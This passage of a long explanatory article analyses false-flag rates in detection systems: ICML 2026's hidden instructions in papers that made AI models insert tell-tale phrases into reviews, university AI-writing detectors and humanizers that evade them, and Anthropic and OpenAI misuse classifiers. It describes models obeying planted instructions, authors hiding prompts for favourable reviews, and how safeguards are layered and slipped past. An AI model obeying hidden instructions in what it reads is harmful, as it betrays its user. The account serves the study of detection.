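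The experiments could not measure this share because their users were simulated. It probably varies with the kind of text, since a blackmailer has more reason than a student to use a stolen account. Investigators could lower it by checking who had logged in to the account and from where, but a longer text or a stronger watermark would not help.

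## Hidden phrases that caught AI-written peer reviews at ICML 2026

The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in the field, wanted to detect peer reviews written by any company's language model. An AI company can watermark text only from its own models, so the organisers instead hid an instruction in each paper they sent to reviewers. It told any AI model to include two particular phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in the answer would usually submit both phrases without noticing.

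### The rules and the rejections

ICML received 24,661 papers that year. With some exceptions, ICML required each paper to have a *reciprocal reviewer*, an author nominated to review other people's papers.

ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. Policy A banned them at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and authors could insist on Policy A for their papers. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference could reject all papers by a reviewer who broke the assigned policy, regardless of the papers' merit.

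In March, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) announced the results on the organisers' behalf. The organisers had flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who were under Policy A. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and the conference rejected the 497 papers they had submitted, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the flagged reviews and dismissed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. The first version of the announcement attributed the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers. A correction on 26 March fixed this but did not change the numbers of flagged reviews and rejected papers.

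*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers under Policy A wrote about 53,000 reviews. The test therefore flagged 1.5% of them.

### Why the phrases were random

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Nihar Shah, one of the four researchers who developed it, was also ICML's scientific integrity chair.

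The organisers drew a phrase at random from a long list, separately for each review. They did not want to look for features that are more common in AI-written text, because someone who naturally writes that way would be suspected repeatedly. What a human reviewer writes cannot depend on the draw, so if a human-written review contains m of the W phrases on the list, the chance that the drawn phrase is among them is m/W, whatever the reviewer's style. The false-flag probability q is therefore the average of m divided by W.

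Rao and colleagues tried three lists of phrases: made-up citations, each combining a common surname with a recent year; opening words such as "This paper explores the key aspect"; and rare technical terms. They counted how often these phrases occurred in 10,022 reviews from a 2021 conference, before ChatGPT existed, and the false-flag figures in the table follow from those counts. They also hid instructions in white text in other papers and had several models review those papers.

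| List | Phrases on the list | Average number in a human review | Expected false flags in 10,022 reviews | AI reviews with the chosen phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 109,989 | 0.032 | 0.003 | 95–100% |
| Opening words | 1,200 | 0.012 | 0.1 | 80–96% |
| Technical terms | 1,000 | 4.6 | 46 | 45–95% |

The technical terms were the 1,000 least frequent keywords in a recent set of conference papers, but nearly every human review contained at least one of them. A list of individually rare phrases can still produce many false flags if people use a large share of them.

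### Controlling the error across the whole pool

Conference organisers want to avoid wrongly flagging even one reviewer. The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of at least one wrongful flag anywhere in the pool. The usual way to limit it is the Bonferroni correction, which sets the error rate allowed for each test by dividing the acceptable overall rate by the number of tests.

If the organisers accept a 5% chance of any false flag among 10,022 reviews, each review can have at most about a 5 in a million chance of being falsely flagged. But a human-written review that contains one of the 109,989 citations already has a 9 in a million chance of a false match. No match could meet the standard, so the test would not flag anyone.

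Rao and colleagues saw that this correction wastes most of the allowance. A human review that contains no listed phrase cannot produce a false match, so it needs no share of it. They proved that the family-wise error rate is at most

total number of listed phrases found in all the reviews / number of phrases on the list

The 10,022 reviews contained about 320 of the listed citations. Dividing that number by 109,989 gives a 0.3% chance of at least one false flag. This is far below the 5% limit, so the organisers can flag every review that contains the citation chosen for it.

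If the total is too high, a program sets aside the reviews that contain the most listed phrases, and the phrases that occur in the most reviews, until the total is low enough. The program must do this without using information about which phrase was drawn for which review, because otherwise the remaining matches would not be a fair test.

To measure how many AI-written reviews this would catch, Rao and colleagues mixed 100 of them, each with its chosen citation, into the 10,022 human ones. The test caught all 100 with the family-wise error rate limited to 1%, and 92 with a limit of 0.1%. It flagged no human review at either limit, and the results were the same with 28,028 reviews from 2024. The test caught far fewer AI-written reviews when it used the shorter lists. At the 1% limit in the smaller pool, it caught only six using the list of opening words and none using the list of technical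 terms.

### Would a larger conference have had more false flags?

ICML drew two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in 10 billion. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of at least one false flag among all the Policy A reviews at 0.0001. This probability is almost equal to nq, so dividing it by 53,000 reviews gives a q of about one in 530 million.

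This is higher than one in 10 billion, probably because a human review can contain several listed phrases and therefore many pairs. A review with eight listed phrases, for example, contains 28 pairs, which would give about the q that the organisers' figure implies. If every review contained eight, using only one phrase per paper would have produced two or three false flags on average, whereas using two put the search deep in the sparse regime.

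A conference with ten times as many reviews could expect 0.001 false flags (nq). It could still expect about 800 true flags, even if the number of AI-written reviews stayed the same. If the organisers were worried, they could hide a third phrase in each paper. With eight listed phrases in a typical review, that would make q about 28,000 times smaller.

Unlike the DNA laboratory in Puckett's case, ICML's organisers could choose, before anyone had written a review, how improbable a coincidental match would be. Adding a third phrase would make a coincidence less likely, but the test would then miss any review in which the model or the reviewer left out one of the three.

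The organisers also reduced the chance of false flags by checking each review only for the phrases hidden in the paper it was about. If they had checked each review for the phrase pairs from all 24,661 papers, they would have made 1.3 billion comparisons and could have expected two or three false flags.

### From a match to misconduct

With 795 flags and an nq of 0.0001, the chance that a particular flag is a coincidence is about one in 8 million. Any realistic doubt therefore comes from the error floor, the innocent ways both phrases could have got into a review. For instance, a reviewer might have discovered the hidden instruction and quoted it as a warning. The organisers had someone read every flagged review to rule this out.

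A match shows that the paper's text passed through a model that followed the hidden instruction, and that some of the model's output ended up in the review. A spelling checker given only the review would not have received the instruction, so Policy A's exception for such tools is unlikely to explain a match. But a match does not show whether the model wrote the whole review or polished a finished one with the paper attached. It also does not show who used the model, since a reviewer may have had help from a student or colleague. Agarwal and colleagues wrote that they were not judging the reviewers' intentions or the quality of the reviews, only stating that each reviewer had used a model "at some point".

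Whether that is misconduct depends on the rule. Kim and colleagues report that the same test flagged nearly 1,000 of about 34,000 reviews under Policy B (2.9%), and that the conference took no action over them. Policy B allowed reviewers to give the paper to a model and have it polish their text, so permitted use could have produced the phrases. Some of the flagged reviewers had probably let the model write the review, which Policy B forbade, but the test cannot distinguish their reviews from those that followed the rule.

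Under Policy A both were forbidden, so a match is very strong evidence that someone broke the rule, but weaker evidence that they did so knowingly. The organisers stressed that everyone under Policy A had either chosen it or said they would accept either policy. But Kim and colleagues mention 486 reviewers who joined late and had to follow Policy A without being asked for a preference, though it is unclear whether the test flagged any of them. In a survey two months after reviewing ended, about 10% of reviewers were unsure which policy had applied to them. Forgetting would have been harder during reviewing, because the website showed a reminder on every paper.

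When a reciprocal reviewer lost a paper over a flagged review, so did all the co-authors, who had not written the review and may have known nothing about it. The one-in-530-million figure is no evidence against them. A conference can still defend such a rule as an incentive for co-authors to choose their reviewer carefully, but better statistics cannot settle that argument.

### What the test missed

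The organisers caught fewer than 5% of the reviewers under Policy A. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, which excluded those already caught, 165 of 732 reviewers under that policy (22.5%) admitted using a model. Respondents may not be typical, but a writing-style classifier also labelled only about half of a sample of reviews of Policy A papers as human-written.

In ICML's own experiments, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. But the test could catch only reviewers who gave a model the marked file and then used the model's words in their review. It would miss someone who asked the model to explain a proof and then wrote the review alone, or someone who pasted only their own draft into a chatbot for polishing. Among all the surveyed reviewers who had used a model, the most common uses were polishing text and understanding the paper.

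Rewording the output does not necessarily remove the mark. When Rao and colleagues had a second model paraphrase AI-written reviews, 94–100% of the fake citations survived, but none of the prescribed opening words did. But a careful reviewer could delete an unfamiliar citation, or find the instruction in the file and remove it. Agarwal and colleagues conceded that the test was easy to evade, especially because people knew about it for almost the entire reviewing period. They said it might catch only the "most egregious and careless" cases.

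### Objections from reviewers

Several survey respondents praised the test but called it "already obsolete" because both reviewers and newer models could get around it. If they are right, future conferences will catch fewer people, but their flags will remain reliable. With a q of one in 530 million, nq would stay at 0.0001 even if the test caught only 1% of AI-written reviews.

Others objected to the policy behind the test. In Theory of Computing Report's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht called the operation a sting in defence of an arbitrary rule. The organisers had based the rule partly on a survey that only 74 people answered. An experiment by Kim and colleagues gives his criticism some support. They randomly moved some papers from Policy B to Policy A, and the acceptance rate was 27.0% for those papers and 26.5% for the rest. But the organisers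 justified the rejections on the grounds that reviewers had broken an agreement other people relied on, not that they had harmed the papers under review.

The same technique caused more trouble at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, later in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for it, wrote that a trap which presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on", according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He had converted a paper to another file format, which made the hidden instruction visible, and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had inserted the instruction. His suspicion was reasonable, since some authors do hide requests for favourable reviews. ICML declared this misconduct in a 2025 statement, quoted by Willison (2025), but accepted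 hidden prompts that detect the use of AI. The NeurIPS committee told reviewers who asked about the instructions not to penalise the papers.

Shah defended the method to The Transmitter, saying that he had "hardly seen such strong support for anything" in his years of work on peer review, and that people were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI-generated reviews without any effort. Some flagged reviewers wrote to the organisers to admit the violation and accept responsibility.

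NeurIPS bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, and a match is close to showing that a reviewer did so. But NeurIPS may not have drawn its phrases at random for each paper, the feature that made ICML's flags so reliable. Its hidden prompt asked for phrases including "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper", and the AI researcher Sara Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. The committee declined to discuss the details. If every paper carried the same phrases, no random draw limited the chance of a coincidence, and q would depend on how often human reviewers write those words.

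## AI-writing detectors at universities

Most universities that look for AI-written coursework use a *detector*, a program that uses a text's style, rather than a planted phrase, to estimate whether a language model wrote it. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are, because models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Others are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. The detector scores each text and flags those that score above a threshold.

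ICML's organisers could calculate the false-flag probability q in advance because they drew their phrases at random. Testers have to measure a detector's q by running the detector on texts known to be written by people and counting the share it flags, and the result may not hold for other writers or other kinds of text. They usually choose texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If students pick up habits from the AI text they read, a q measured on essays from 2021 may be too low for essays from 2026.

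### Vanderbilt's 750 papers

Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities use, added an AI detector to its software in April 2023. Vanderbilt University's *Turnitin's new AI writing detection and what it means for your teaching* (2023) advised staff to treat a flag only as a reason to look more closely at a student's work, and called false positives "not just a possibility, but an inevitability".

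Four months later, Vanderbilt switched the detector off. In *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), the university noted that Turnitin claimed a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers Vanderbilt submitted in 2022. The university also objected that Turnitin did not explain how the detector worked, and that detectors were more likely to flag writing by non-native speakers of English.

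If nobody used AI, nq is 750, which is how many innocent students the university might accuse. Precision also depends on how many papers are AI-written. Suppose the detector catches 80% of those.

| Papers | AI-written | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 10% | 6,000 | 675 | 90% |
| 75,000 | 0.5% | 300 | 746 | 29% |
| 150,000 | 10% | 12,000 | 1,350 | 90% |
| 150,000 | 0.5% | 600 | 1,492 | 29% |

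The detector is 80 times as likely to flag an AI-written paper as a human-written one, however common AI-written papers are. If one paper in ten is AI-written, about 10% of flags are false, which puts the detector in the mixed regime. If only one in 200 is AI-written, about 71% of flags are false.

If the base rate stays constant, doubling the number of papers doubles the false accusations but leaves precision unchanged. A larger university therefore does more total harm with the same detector, but it has no more reason to doubt any one flag than a smaller one does.

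A university that wants to limit its total number of false flags needs a lower q as it grows. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) propose that institutions set a "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate they will accept, and adjust the detector's threshold to meet it. If Vanderbilt could tolerate ten false flags a year, its cap would be one in 7,500. In their test, the detector Pangram missed only about 1% of the text from most AI models at a stricter cap of one in 10,000. But the test included only 1,992 human passages, far too few to confirm a rate that low.

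### How many papers are AI-written?

The 10% scenario is now closer to reality than the 0.5% one. Turnitin (2026) reports that since October 2025, its detector has rated about 15% of essays as more than 80% AI-written, up from 3% at the detector's launch. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) puts the figure at 19.4% for US institutions and says half of all the student work Turnitin checked showed at least some AI writing. In Australia, 10% of assignments were above the 80% mark, according to UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026).

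These are shares of papers flagged, not papers known to be AI-written, but they limit the share of flags that can be false. If a detector flags a share f of all papers and wrongly flags a share q of human ones, at most q/f of its flags can be false. Using Turnitin's 1% for q, that limit was one third in April 2023 and is now one fifteenth. Flags are now more likely to be right simply because more students use AI.

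Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) provide independent evidence in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They ran the detector GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, most of them with five essays each. The programme had banned AI, but GPTZero labelled at least one essay as AI-written, with high confidence, for 56% of applicants in 2025, compared with 0.8% of those who applied between 2020 and 2022, almost none of whom could have used ChatGPT. If that error rate still held in 2025, at most one in 70 of the applicants flagged that year had written every essay unaided.

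### Error rates in recent tests

Other researchers have tested detectors on texts from before ChatGPT. Jabarian and Imas took their passages from novels, news, blogs, reviews and résumés. The research organisation Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words by 99 published writers. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of scholarly articles. The table shows how often each detector labelled a human-written text as AI-written.

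| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Isley and colleagues | admissions essays, 2020–2022 | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | not tested |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% | not tested |

A detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.6%, which would mean about 450 false flags among Vanderbilt's 75,000 papers. Of the passages tested, only the admissions essays are much like coursework.

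There is less independent evidence on Turnitin's detector. Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023) reports that the company tested it on 800,000 pieces of academic writing from before ChatGPT. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a small outside test in which Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University submitted 81 essays. Turnitin flagged none of the essays written entirely by people.

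The error rate also depends on what a university counts as a flag. GPTZero labels some texts "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. If the master's programme had counted those too, at any level of confidence, it would have wrongly flagged 1.4% of the essays from 2020 instead of 0.1%, and 6.4% of the applicants instead of 0.7%. If errors were independent across an applicant's five essays, 6.8% of applicants would be wrongly flagged. The actual figure is close to that, so most of the wrongly flagged applicants must have had only one flagged essay, and the errors were not concentrated among a few people with a machine-like style.

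Detectors catch nearly all AI text from students who make no effort to hide it. In Epoch AI's test, they missed at most 1% of the passages that a model wrote from a simple prompt, but 10–18% when the model imitated an author's style from five writing samples. Karr and colleagues ran AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection, and Pangram and GPTZero then flagged fewer than 4% of them. Jabarian and Imas tried a different humanizer, which barely affected Pangram but caused GPTZero to miss about half or more of the AI text. The 80% sensitivity in the Vanderbilt example is therefore too low for students who don't disguise their AI text and may be far too high for those who do.

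### Non-native speakers of English

Vanderbilt's concern about non-native speakers goes back to a 2023 study by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They tested seven detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors made almost no errors on the American essays but wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL ones. On average, they flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes the study.

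The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had especially predictable wording. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary sound more native, the detectors flagged far fewer of the essays. A student could therefore reduce the risk of a false accusation by having ChatGPT reword an essay.

Newer commercial detectors may have overcome this problem. Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who submitted scores from TOEFL or a similar exam.

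Results for freely available detectors vary enormously. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) examined 135,389 manuscripts that non-native academics had sent to an editing company, which employs one of the three researchers. On the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, 13 detectors had false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Professional editing by a person raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so it does not directly measure bias against non-native writers.

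Other groups may also face a higher risk. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, found that a detector flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums on Reddit and 1.5% from general ones. But that detector dates from 2019, and it is unclear whether current ones show the same gap.

### When students may use AI to polish their text

So far, a false flag has meant a flag on a text that someone wrote without AI. At a university that lets students polish their own writing with AI, a flag on an essay polished this way is also false, because the student has broken no rule.

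Such flags could be very common. Karr and colleagues asked Google's Gemini to improve the prose of human-written abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. The rates may be lower for students who only correct their grammar, because the instructions to Gemini allowed more extensive rewriting.

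Suppose that 10% of Vanderbilt's 75,000 papers are AI-written, that students have used AI with permission to polish another 20%, and that the detector flags half of the polished papers. It then flags 6,000 AI-written papers, 7,500 polished ones and 525 of the rest. Only 43% of the flagged papers break the rules, even though the detector wrongly flags just 1% of papers written without AI.

In Atamhenwan's test, Turnitin's percentage score often overstated the AI share of essays that were 15–40% AI-written and understated it in those that were 70–100% AI-written. The score therefore does not reliably separate the two groups.

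Karr and colleagues also ran the detectors on unaltered abstracts from 2023–2025. Pangram flagged 2% of those in chemistry and 27% of those in theology. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the older abstracts from the same fields, so it is more likely that theologians had used AI more often than chemists than that detectors treat disciplines unevenly, as Karr and colleagues suggest.

### Thousands of cases at Australian Catholic University

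Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents seen by the broadcaster ABC. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, reports that the deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called these figures "substantially overstated". Broadley said ACU had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, which would be about 1,500 students if the total was right. She also said about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

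These figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of the 6,000 cases concerned AI, only 600 did not. Half of the confirmed breaches did not involve AI, so at most 1,200 breaches could have been confirmed. But dismissing a quarter of the referrals would leave about 4,500 cases. Either more than 3,000 of these ended in some other way, perhaps with a finding of minor "poor academic practice", or the number of AI cases given in the documents is too high.

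Even exact figures would not show the detector's precision. Lecturers could refer students for reasons other than a detector flag, and ACU may have dismissed some cases against students who had used AI and upheld some against students who had not.

Broadley said ACU immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence, but the documents obtained by the ABC suggest that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. One student, whose essay Turnitin had rated as 84% AI-written, asked for further evidence and received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. A nursing student waited six months for ACU to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she waited, and she believes this was one reason she missed out on a graduate job.

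ACU's *Student usage of AI tools* (August 2023) had warned staff that a positive score did not automatically mean misconduct. Its *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025) announced that the university would "pilot turning off" the detector from 17 March 2025. Bergin reports that ACU abandoned the detector after finding it ineffective.

### Should a flag prompt an enquiry?

The University of Melbourne still uses Turnitin's detector. The university tells staff in *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* that a high score is not proof of misconduct, and suggests using the detector only on texts of more than 300 words. Turnitin's vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, likewise told Times Higher Education that a flag should start a conversation between teacher and student.

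The numbers support this approach if few students have permission to polish their work with AI. When 10% of papers are AI-written, a flag raises the probability that a given paper is AI-written from 10% to 90%. That is enough to justify questions, but a university that punished students on the flag alone would be wrong one time in ten. Drafts, a file's version history or a conversation about the essay could settle many cases, because they are evidence the detector did not use. A hearing adds little if it only revisits the score. One Melbourne student told UMSU, the student union, that the panel had asked only why their writing might have come up as AI-generated.

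Banning detectors would not end false accusations, because lecturers would still have their own suspicions, which are weaker evidence than a detector's flag. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. When an officer thought an essay was probably AI-written, GPTZero also classified it as AI-written 68% of the time, which implies a likelihood ratio of about two. If 10% of papers are AI-written, about one in five of the papers such a reader suspects would be AI-written. Raters in a smaller study, *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, did worse, judging 13 of 30 human texts to be AI-written and another 12 to be mixed.

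Opponents reply that even an enquiry harms an innocent student. The Conversation's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* recommends shorter investigations and psychological support. A detector's report is also hard to rebut because it gives only a score, whereas a plagiarism checker shows the source a student allegedly copied. Accused students may therefore have to prove their innocence, as the University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) argues.

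Karr and colleagues add that detectors may lead universities to punish the wrong students, since a student who openly polishes an essay is more likely to be flagged than one who runs an AI-written essay through a humanizer. They would still allow universities to use a score, but only as one input alongside drafts, revision histories and the student's explanation.

Some universities have changed their assessments instead. The University of New England (UNE) in Australia switched off Turnitin's detector in February 2026. Its students may now use AI freely in learning tasks, and the university verifies their abilities through tasks done in controlled settings. It no longer needs to know who wrote a take-home essay, but it can't use one as proof of what a student can do.

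## Misuse classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI

A university can redesign its assessments and stop using a detector, but an AI company that wants to prevent its models from being used for cyberattacks, biological weapons or child abuse has to look for such misuse among its customers. Nearly all of them are doing something harmless. Using a strong model to check every conversation would be expensive, so companies screen in stages. A cheap classifier checks all traffic, and a stronger one examines whatever the first flags. The company may then block an answer or act against the account.

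### One query in 2,000

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's screening for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while writing an answer, so it adds almost no computation. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the exchange. The system refuses if a weighted average of the two scores is too high.

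In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Out of a million queries, about 55,000 reached the second stage and 500 would have been refused. The first stage can raise many false alarms without causing many refusals because the second stage clears about 99% of the queries it receives.

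The evidence from the two stages multiplies:

likelihood ratio of a refusal = (s₁/q₁) × (s₂/q₂)

Here s₁ and q₁ are the sensitivity and false-flag probability of the first stage, and s₂ and q₂ are those of the second stage among exchanges that the first passes to it. If both stages tend to flag the same innocent exchanges, q₂ is high and the second stage adds little. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. But they measured this on attempts to obtain dangerous information, so it is better evidence about missed cases than about false flags.

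The 0.05% includes both justified and mistaken refusals, so q is at most about one in 2,000 queries. This figure alone does not give the precision, which depends on how many people were really seeking forbidden help. The table assumes that the system catches 80% of those people.

| Real attempts per million queries | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 492 | 2% |
| 100 | 80 | 420 | 16% |
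| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |

Most refusals are mistaken unless at least one query in about 3,200 is a real attempt at misuse. The available figures don't include the share of refusals that were correct.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for an earlier version. The earlier figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in 5,000 conversations. The 0.05% is a share of queries, and a conversation can contain many queries, so the two figures may not be comparable. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own version of the older design on production traffic, where it refused 0.073% of queries. By that comparison, the new system cut refusals by about a third while withstanding attacks better.

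### OpenAI's cyber monitor

OpenAI uses a similar cascade for cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), published with a coding model, describes a first classifier that only decides whether a text is about cybersecurity and a second model that reasons about what kind of activity it is. OpenAI calls work that could serve attack or defence "dual-use". The monitor is meant to flag high-risk dual-use work, such as large-scale scanning for weaknesses, and harmful actions, such as stealing passwords, but not low-risk dual-use work.

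| Stage and test material | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier, texts resembling real traffic | over 90% | not published |
| Reasoning monitor, difficult user prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Reasoning monitor, difficult model answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four flagged answers were therefore false alarms. OpenAI accepted this to catch more dangerous exchanges, and wrote that its safeguards would "sometimes accidentally prevent low-risk use". It had also chosen unusually hard test cases, including dangerous exchanges that an earlier monitor had missed and borderline cases between low-risk and high-risk work.

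Calculating q from these figures requires the share of true cases in the test set. If that share was 10%, the monitor wrongly flagged about 15% of the harmless prompts and 31% of the harmless answers. If it was 20%, the rates were about 33% and 70%. Neither pair of rates applies to ordinary traffic, where most harmless requests are much easier to recognise and true cases are rarer. The first difference raises precision and the second lowers it, so precision in everyday use could be higher or lower than in the test.

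This monitor can correctly flag a prompt from someone who is not misusing the model. For example, a company may pay a consultant to break into its network, which is high-risk dual-use work that the monitor is meant to flag. If half of the correctly flagged prompts in the test had come from people who were not misusing the model, only about 19% of all flagged prompts would have come from misusers.

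OpenAI may route a flagged user's traffic to a less capable model, and it tracks repeated flags on each account. Automated systems and sometimes human reviewers examine flagged coding sessions further, and OpenAI may then send a warning, restrict access, or suspend or ban the account. A single account can serve thousands of people if its owner has built an app on the model. OpenAI lets these customers attach an identifier to each of their users, so it can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

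### When either check can block

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), one layer of its image safeguards checks the request and another checks the finished image, and either can block it. OpenAI tested them with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In the standard mode, the request layer caught 77.2% of the forbidden images that resulted, the image layer caught 87.3%, and the two together caught 96.1%. The combined rate is close to the 97.1% expected if the layers' misses were independent.

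This arrangement catches more misuse than either layer alone, but the false flags of the two layers roughly add up. In a cascade, an innocent exchange is refused only if both stages flag it, so the false-flag probabilities multiply, but any misuse that the first stage misses goes undetected.

The same test gives no false-flag rate. OpenAI reports that 99.1% of the outputs were safe, but it counts every blocked image as safe, so a system that blocked everything would score 100%.

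### Half the flags, the same number of abusive images

To find images of child sexual abuse, companies first compare the digital fingerprints of images with those of known abuse images, as Apple planned to do. They then use a classifier to find abuse images that nobody has catalogued. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. Fingerprint matches led to 12,614 of these reports, and the classifier led to 2,018. The figures cover only reports that Anthropic decided to send, so they don't show how many harmless images its systems flagged.

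OpenAI released a new image classifier in November 2026 and offered it free to vetted organisations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, in a test on images users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones.

If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, the new one flags 520. Both sets contain the same number of abusive images, so precision rises by a factor of 1,000/520, or about 1.9. OpenAI achieved this by lowering q, while the pool and its base rate stayed the same.

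How far q fell depends on the old tool's precision, which is not in the announcement as reported. The old tool's precision cannot have been above 52%, because the new tool's would then exceed 100%.

| Old precision | New precision | Reduction in false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 10% | 19% | 53% |
| 40% | 77% | 80% |

Three companies tested the classifier early and measured different things. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image-generation models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse images, which is its precision for that threshold and pool. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The precision there may differ from the ban rate, since a company may confirm a flag without banning anyone. SafetyKit measured sensitivity and found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

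The classifier's sensitivity also varies with the race of the people in the images. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier detected about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups reported. They praise OpenAI for publishing these figures, because other developers of such classifiers do not, and they expect similar gaps elsewhere.

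### What banned users' appeals can show

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and has continued to publish its numbers of bans, appeals and reversals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 0.14% |
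| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 0.37% |

The last column is not a false-flag rate. The number of people who appealed was only about 3% to 5% of the number who lost their accounts. Someone who is wrongly banned may not think an appeal is worth the trouble, especially if they had a free account and can use another company's chatbot. Reversals also exclude any valid appeal that Anthropic rejected.

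The share of appeals that succeeded is also a poor estimate of the error rate for all bans, because innocent people are probably more likely to appeal than people who know they broke the rules. The two figures give a rough range for the number of mistaken bans in the first half of 2026. If the only people wrongly banned were those who appealed successfully, 42,000 bans (0.37%) were mistakes. If people who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans were mistakes. The true number is probably between these, though the lower figure could be too high if Anthropic reinstated some people who had broken a rule.

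Even with an exact count of mistaken bans, calculating q would require the number of innocent accounts. If there were 100 million, for example, the range for mistaken bans would give a q between 0.04% and 1.2% over six months. This q would cover all kinds of ban, since Anthropic does not divide the total into cyber, biological and other cases.

The rise in bans is equally hard to interpret. In August 2025, Anthropic explained its ban count by citing only its usage policy, but in its report for the second half of that year, it also cited its terms of service and supported regions. Banning many accounts from unsupported regions could multiply the count without any increase in misuse.

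A company can also respond to a flag with less than a ban. ChatGPT now warns people who appear to be looking for child abuse material, removes the conversation and pauses their access for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. A person wrongly flagged once therefore loses a conversation and a day's access.

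### Innocent people who resemble misusers

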